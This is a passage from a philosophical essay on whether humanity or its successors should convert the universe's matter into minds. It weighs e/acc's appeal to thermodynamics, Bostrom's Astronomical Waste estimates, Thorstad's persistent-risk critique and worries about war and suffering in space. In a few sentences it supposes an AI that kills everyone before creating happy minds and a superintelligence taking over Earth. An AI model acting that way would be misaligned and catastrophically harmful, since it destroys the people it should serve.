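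Moravec avoids the problem of zombies, which act intelligently without being conscious, by attributing consciousness even to simple programs. He says that a chess program's consciousness is "pure chess". If a program that simple is conscious, zombies are unlikely, but being conscious may then involve so little that filling a galaxy with it would achieve little.

Successor minds would need good aims as well as feelings, because more computing could easily make the universe worse. Moravec expects future superminds to remember human history in such detail that the people in it live again, many times and in many versions. He even thinks we are almost certainly in one of these replays now. If he is right, the superminds have also rerun every plague and massacre, with victims who suffer as much as the originals did.

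Lloyd points out in *Computational capacity of the universe* that every physical system registers information merely by existing. A rock therefore already computes in a minimal sense, so calling unused matter idle doesn't help justify turning it into computronium. The conversion changes what the rock computes, and whether that is an improvement depends on whom the new computation benefits.

Kurzweil and More could accept this. In a passage reproduced in *Ray Kurzweil on Accelerating Change*, Kurzweil says that matter will acquire creativity, beauty and the ability to love, as well as intelligence. More's definition of extropy includes experience, vitality and diversity. These are better goals than bare computation, but they conflict. Moravec's streamlined minds would have more intelligence and information than ours, and perhaps much less diversity. More doesn't say how to weigh his eight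 ingredients, so it is unclear whether extropy would rise or fall.

### Whether the universe has a will to follow

Proponents of e/acc try to settle such questions with physics. The weakest step in their argument is the last, which infers what we should do from what the universe favours. A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her body to feed younger living things. No patient would accept that reasoning, even if the doctor was right about where her body's nutrients would go.

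A contributor to the forum discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc?* says supporters tend to answer this objection by arguing that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. Like Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable, this reply doesn't show that the outcome would be good. A participant in another discussion, *What's the deal with effective accelerationism (e/acc)?*, suggests that a strict follower might regard love and friendship as humanity's rebellion against the universe's true goal of entropy. Accepting this view would mean giving up most of what makes people want a future at all.

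The physics doesn't clearly support turning matter into minds either. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy increases, but the law doesn't set the rate or require intelligence. Black holes are far better at producing entropy than civilisations. The one at the centre of our galaxy has more entropy than all the stars in the observable universe combined. If the goal were to produce entropy, dropping matter into black holes would work better than building computers with it.

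Jezos and bayeslord could reply that they want civilisation to convert energy into "utility", not only into entropy. This is a more attractive aim, but thermodynamics doesn't determine what is useful or to whom. They would have to defend the aim against competing moral views.

### Leaving some matter alone

More's first principle had been called "Boundless Expansion", a name that even his allies disliked. More (2000) told a mailing list that he had renamed it "Perpetual Progress" because people thought the old name meant that extropians wanted to "pave over the universe". The revised principle still called for expanding into the universe without end.

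People could want to leave matter alone for several reasons. Another planet might have life, perhaps too simple for a passing probe to notice. Many people would also be sorry to lose Saturn's rings or a sky full of stars, even if they never meant to use them. Someone can value a mountain for what it is, and object to quarrying it however useful the stone would be, without thinking that rocks have interests.

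More's principles partly support such people, because he rejects coercion even for the good of the whole. Mercury belongs to nobody, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids any country from claiming it. A group that dismantled it in 31 years would make a permanent choice for everyone else.

Advocates of expansion could make room for this by leaving one galaxy in every thousand untouched, which would reduce what they could build by only a tenth of 1 per cent. Competition would make such an agreement harder to keep. In Moravec's future the untouched galaxies would be the last unclaimed territory, and whoever broke the agreement first would gain an advantage. Protecting them would require an authority that lasted billions of years and reached across distances that light takes millions of years to cross.

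### Why unused matter doesn't stay as it is

Defenders of expansion can fairly reply to people who want the universe left as it is that it will change anyway. The Sun gives off its energy whether or not anyone uses it, and in seven or eight billion years it will probably swell up and swallow Mercury. Other stars will burn out, and galaxies we could once have visited will move permanently out of reach. Leaving them alone preserves them only for a while, and as far as anyone knows, nobody will be there to enjoy them for most of that time.

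Expansion could provide many things people already want, including much longer lives, discoveries that need enormous computers, and settlements distant enough to survive a disaster on Earth. People who dislike their governments might find room to try something else. Someone could want these things without believing that intelligence is good in itself or accepting Bostrom's further argument that the universe's matter could support vast numbers of future lives. But those who send the machines would have to make sure the machines shared their aims, because no one could call back a probe travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light.

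People have plenty of time to decide what they want the rest of the affectable universe for. It loses only about one part in five billion of its volume each year, so if they took a million years to decide, they would lose about 0.02 per cent of it.

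## Bostrom's argument from future lives

Even the tiny fraction of the affectable universe lost in a million years of waiting could support a great many lives, and Bostrom estimates how many in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Stars are already burning where nobody lives, and he counts this as a loss because an advanced civilisation could have used the energy to support happy lives.

### How many lives each second of delay costs

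Bostrom considers only the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes our own, and assumes it contains 10<sup>13</sup> stars. He makes one estimate for people with ordinary bodies and another for simulated people. For simulated people, he supposes that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second and that a human mind needs 10<sup>17</sup>, so each star could power 10<sup>25</sup> simulated people at once. If everyone lives for a century, the number of people the supercluster can hold at once is also the number of lives lost in a century of delay.

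| | Biological people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| People per star | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| People in the supercluster (× 10<sup>13</sup>) | 10<sup>23</sup> | 10<sup>38</sup> |
| Lives lost per second (÷ 3.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds in a century) | 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> |

Bostrom rounds the last figure up to 10<sup>29</sup> and describes the biological loss as more than ten trillion lives a second.

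The biological estimate depends mostly on the number of stars. Bostrom assumes ten billion people around each star, slightly more than Earth's present population. If settlers could live around only one star in a million, the loss would still be about 30 million lives a second.

The larger estimate depends on how much computing a mind needs. Most experts at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop expected no more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second. Even that much would allow about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> simulated lives a second, far more than the biological figure. The assumption that simulated people would be conscious is less secure. If they wouldn't be, the larger estimate falls to zero, leaving only the biological one.

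Both estimates also assume that future lives would be worth living and that their value adds up. Bostrom says the second assumption can be relaxed, as long as some significant part of what matters adds up this way. He also says the argument still works with some discounting of future benefits. But at a constant rate of 1 per cent a year, a life 10,000 years from now would count for about 10<sup>−44</sup> of a life today, which would make even the larger estimate negligible. Many philosophers reject such discounting, because they don't see why a happy life should matter less because it comes later.

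### Why safety matters more than speed

Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants to maximise total well-being should not hurry to settle the supercluster, even if settling it one second sooner adds 10<sup>29</sup> lives. His reason is that extinction would lose all of the time in which people could use the stars, while delay loses only a little of it. Followers of e/acc do want to speed expansion up, but they appeal to thermodynamics rather than to a count of lives.

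If the stars remain usable for a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1 per cent of that time, or ten million years of delay. By the same arithmetic, a project that brought settlement forward by a century would be worthwhile only if it raised the risk of extinction by less than one in ten million. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who use Bostrom's phrase now usually mean the value lost through failed or flawed expansion, not through delay.

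Advocates of speed can accept this reasoning and still argue that going faster is safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for this in a 2020 paper. In his economic model, as people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The risk of extinction rises at first and then falls, and faster growth gets humanity through the dangerous period sooner.

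In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments that the danger will pass, but he doubts that the model fits the risks people worry about most. In the model, danger comes from consumption, whereas engineered diseases and misaligned AI come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, even though each country would rather let others pay.

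Bostrom's argument doesn't support waiting forever. He counts anything that permanently and drastically limits the potential of intelligent life as a catastrophe like extinction, so a temporary halt to AI could be well worthwhile, but a permanent one might lose nearly all of that potential. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he describes how a temporary halt could become permanent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each group may prefer to wait a few more decades, and its successors will have the same reason to wait again.

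### Which minds should fill the future

Someone who holds the total view need not care whether future minds are enhanced humans or AIs, provided they live equally well. Bostrom wants to preserve "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include minds without human ancestors. An AI that killed everyone and then created 10<sup>38</sup> happy minds would have done something terrible, but on the total view the gain would vastly outweigh the loss. Shiller's case for replacing humanity similarly relies on judging outcomes by how good the lives are, regardless of whose they are.

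In practice, the total view gives a strong reason to prefer digital minds. By Bostrom's figures, a star could support 10<sup>15</sup> times as many simulated people as biological ones. Descendants of today's humans could join the simulated population by uploading, but improving biological bodies could not make up the difference in numbers. Even someone who gave digital minds only a one-in-a-million chance of being conscious would expect a billion times as many conscious lives from them as from biological people.

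The person-affecting view gives very different advice. When Bostrom wrote in 2003, sudden extinction would have deprived about six billion people of an average of 40 years of life each. He considers that a huge disaster but comparable in scale to poverty and disease, so preventing it would not automatically come before everything else. The calculation changes if some people now alive might live long enough to benefit from settling space, and he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1 per cent. People who hold the person-affecting view therefore have reason to want life extension and rapid progress as well as safety.

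Bostrom's 2026 paper makes this trade-off explicit. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Building it immediately then increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years instead, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

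That comparison is between launching now and never launching. Bostrom also gives a formula for how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. When the risk falls by a tenth of its current value each year, the best delay is about eight months for an initial risk of 20 per cent and about nine years for an initial risk of 50 per cent.

The simple calculation leaves out a lot. Bostrom notes that *x* can stand for the expected share of people who die. The same calculation would then justify a launch certain to kill 96 of every 100 people, because the four survivors would live more years in total than all 100 would have lived without it (4 × 1,400 = 5,600, compared with 100 × 40 = 4,000). Almost everyone would find that monstrous. A reader of the forum version of Bostrom's paper also objected that people want things other than more years for themselves, such as happy lives for their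 children and a world that doesn't end.

Life extension without superintelligence would ease the conflict between the two views. Bostrom imagines a treatment, available in five years, that slows age-related decline by 90 per cent. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then expose people to about the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now. People who care only about the living would have much less reason to hurry, so those who care about all future lives would get the long delay that safety may require.

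Some kinds of enhancement don't help existing people. On the person-affecting view, embryo selection doesn't benefit the child, because it only changes which child is born, but editing an embryo can. Bostrom makes a similar exception for fertilised eggs in a footnote to *Astronomical Waste*.

### The repugnant conclusion

Many people reject the total view because of what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. However good the lives in a population are, the total view ranks some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living higher. Bostrom's numbers provide an extreme example. If 10<sup>23</sup> biological people each had a well-being of 90, the total would be 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. If 10<sup>38</sup> simulated people each had a well-being of one trillionth, the total would be 10<sup>26</sup>, more than ten times as high.

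The example is somewhat realistic, since a civilisation that maximised its numbers might resemble Hanson's world of copied workers who earn only enough to keep running. A defender of the total view could reply that the same resources would usually create more well-being if used for fewer, richer lives. Whether this is true depends on how much computation happiness requires, which nobody knows.

Other theories have disturbing results too. Suppose 100 people each have a well-being of 9, and we judge populations by their average well-being. Adding one tormented person at −10 lowers the average to 8.8, while adding 100 people with decent lives at 5 lowers it to 7. By this standard, adding the tormented person is better. In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists published a joint statement arguing that a theory can be acceptable even if it leads to the repugnant conclusion.

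Bostrom's argument can also work without the pure total view. Suppose we count a new life as an improvement only to the extent that its well-being exceeds 5. Lives at one trillionth would then make the outcome worse, but 10<sup>38</sup> lives at 8 would still add an astronomical amount of value. This rule has its own problem, because it implies that creating enough people at 4, whose lives are worth living, is worse than creating a few in misery. So the repugnant conclusion is a good reason to doubt the total view but a weaker reason to dismiss Bostrom's concern about extinction. The person-affecting view challenges his argument more directly, because on that view failing to create happy people is not a loss.

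### Thorstad on persistent risk

Thorstad accepts the total view for the sake of argument and criticises Bostrom's mathematics. Bostrom compares survival with extinction as if a civilisation that escaped extinction once would go on to settle the stars. But if a serious risk returned every century, the civilisation would probably not last long enough to do so.

Thorstad begins with a model in which each century has the same value *v* and the same chance *r* of ending in extinction. Adding up the centuries that humanity might survive to see gives

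expected value of the future = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1 per cent it is worth 999. If we reduce the risk in this century alone by a fraction *f*, the gain is *fv* whatever the starting risk, where *v* is the value of one century. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century whether it falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1. A higher starting risk leaves more to remove but also lowers the expected value of the future, and these two effects cancel.

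At a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, taking one percentage point off this century's risk is worth five years, compared with ten million in Bostrom's result.

Bostrom could reply that later centuries will be worth more as people spread through space. The table gives Thorstad's figures for the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries as valuable as the present one. Cubic growth represents settlers moving outwards in every direction at a fixed speed.

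| How value grows | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 75 million |

Growth strengthens the argument greatly when the risk of extinction is low but much less when it is high. People who think extinction is likely therefore have less reason to treat preventing it as astronomically valuable, unless they expect the danger to end. Thorstad calls this expectation the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk were 20 per cent per century for two centuries and then fell to 0.01 per cent, reducing this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 160 centuries. If the high risk lasted 20 centuries, the same reduction would be worth only three.

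*Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* outlines a related criticism from another of Thorstad's papers. A small improvement in the chance of surviving the whole future can require an extremely low risk in every century. For even a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need an average risk below about one in two million per century. Bostrom's "single percentage point" is therefore far harder to achieve if it refers to the entire future than to one dangerous event.

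The best reply is that some dangers may arise only once. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to Thorstad, points out that creating superintelligence is a transition, and people who survive it may never face that risk again. A friendly superintelligence might also protect them from other risks. The essay gives a 5 to 10 per cent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. If surviving this century brought a 5 per cent chance of a further billion years, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would add about 500,000 years in expectation, which is a twentieth of Bostrom's figure but still far more than five years.

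This reply concerns whether AI could end the dangerous period. Thorstad says in a footnote to his 2023 paper that he won't address this question because it is too difficult to settle there. He has shown that Bostrom's argument needs some route to lasting safety, but he hasn't shown that no such route exists.

### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

The philosopher Richard Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that such a route needn't be likely for the expected stakes to be enormous. A 1 per cent chance of an astronomically good future is enough, so a critic can't dismiss the stakes by showing that such a future probably won't happen. Bentham's Bulldog calculates that if a future of 10<sup>52</sup> happy people has only a 0.01 per cent chance of being possible, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10<sup>20</sup> would still add 10<sup>28</sup> lives on average.

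Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, answers that people can't assign a claim a 1 per cent chance without evidence. He invents a rival hypothesis in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, and says he might give it a probability below 10<sup>−100</sup>. The time of perils hypothesis is more plausible, but it combines the claims that risk is very high now, will soon fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or more, and will then stay low for millions of years. Thorstad doesn't think this combination obviously deserves a probability of 1 per cent, or even one in 100,000.

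Chappell replied in the comments that the Christmas carol scenario is nowhere near as credible, and that his numbers only illustrated how expected value works. He also objected that Thorstad had called the arguments for the hypothesis "inconclusive" in his earlier paper, which doesn't show that the hypothesis has a negligible probability. Chappell is right about that, but Thorstad is also right that anyone who uses the 1 per cent figure in a decision has to defend it.

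Thorstad hopes to reduce the estimated value of preventing extinction step by step, a strategy he calls "shedding zeroes", but it would take many steps. Bostrom's biological estimate comes to 10<sup>30</sup> lives over a billion years. A project that reduced the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 would save 10<sup>25</sup> of them on average, about 10<sup>15</sup> times as many as are alive today. Even if only one in a trillion of those lives could exist, the project would be worth more than saving everyone now living.

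Relying on such small chances is uncomfortable, but Beckstead and Thomas explain in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* why it is also hard to avoid. Suppose someone certain to live one more good year can swap it for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten. Refusing seems timid. Each later swap again multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. After 10,000 swaps, the person would have about one chance in 22,000 of an unimaginably long life and would otherwise die at once. Most people would want to stop long before then, but stopping at any point means refusing ten times as many years because of a tiny reduction in the odds.

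Bostrom's argument is most convincing when it doesn't depend on extremely small probabilities. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that spending a billion dollars well has at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. They point out that cyclists wear helmets to guard against smaller risks. If this estimate and a 5 per cent chance of lasting safety are both reasonable, accepting the argument doesn't require acting like the person who makes 10,000 swaps. If the true numbers are closer to one in a trillion, it requires a kind of gamble that few people would accept elsewhere.

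### Deudney on war and tyranny in space

Supporters of space settlement often present it as the route to lasting safety, because one disaster could not kill people on many planets. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settlement would make humanity less safe. He points out that the most important military use of space so far has been as a fast route for nuclear missiles between continents. People who could steer asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. Colonies on different worlds might become independent and eventually evolve into different species, with powerful weapons and little reason to trust one another.

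Deudney also fears tyranny. Settlers who depend on machines for air would find it hard to resist whoever controlled the machines, and a government that dominated the space around Earth could threaten everyone on Earth. He proposes giving up plans for colonies and using space to monitor the environment and verify arms control.

Toby Ord's estimates, which Thorstad uses, suggest that early settlements would make humanity only slightly safer. Ord puts the total risk of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, but the risk from natural events at only one in ten thousand and from climate change at one in a thousand. If settlement removed both the natural and climate risks but increased the risk of a war that killed everyone by more than about one in a thousand, it would do more harm than good. Thorstad adds that a superintelligence able to take over Earth would have little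 trouble overcoming "a few stubborn Martian colonists".

Distance may offer more protection later. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that people spread across many light years could have years to prepare for a catastrophe that began elsewhere. But distance also makes agreements hard to enforce. Rivals who can't inspect one another might attack out of fear, and a single power strong enough to stop them might be the tyranny that Deudney warns about.

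Bostrom can accept much of this on his own arithmetic. If delaying settlement loses little value, people can wait until they have institutions or machines capable of keeping the peace. Deudney's objection is more serious if no such institutions are possible, because waiting would then never make expansion safe. In that case, humanity might do better to remain a long-lived civilisation on Earth.

### The chance of spreading suffering

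Expansion could also succeed and fill the universe with lives not worth living. Bostrom calls it a weak, or undemanding, assumption that future lives would be worthwhile, since people usually think present lives are, and an advanced civilisation could provide at least minimally good conditions. But it might not provide them for everyone. People today kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after short and miserable lives on factory farms. Settlers might take wild animals to new planets, or run enormous numbers of simulations without knowing or caring whether anyone inside them suffered.

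This risk is much harder to dismiss than the Christmas carols. Chappell accepts that a chance of an extremely bad future could cancel out a small chance of an extremely good one. Suppose expansion has a 95 per cent chance of creating lives worth +1 each and a 5 per cent chance of creating equally many lives worth −1 each. The average is +0.9 per life, so expansion looks very good. If the bad lives are worth −20 each, the average falls to −0.05, and multiplying that by an astronomical number of lives makes expansion look extremely bad.

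People disagree deeply about how to make that comparison. Some think no amount of happiness can compensate for the worst torture, so they would reject Bostrom's goal even if very few future lives were terrible. Others expect terrible lives to be rare because almost nobody wants to create them, whereas many want to create happy ones. This is a good reason for some optimism, but people have caused a great deal of suffering through indifference, without wanting it.

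The risk also gives people who hope for expansion a reason to work on more than survival. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, who wrote an influential 2016 essay on astronomical suffering, recommend improving the future instead of trying to prevent expansion, partly because people with many different values can support improving it. MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion in *Better Futures* (2025), from a more hopeful starting point. For example, if humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving but would then achieve only a tenth of the good it could, the expected result is 8 per cent of the best possible. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10 per cent, while ensuring that a surviving civilisation achieved its full potential would raise it to 80 per cent.
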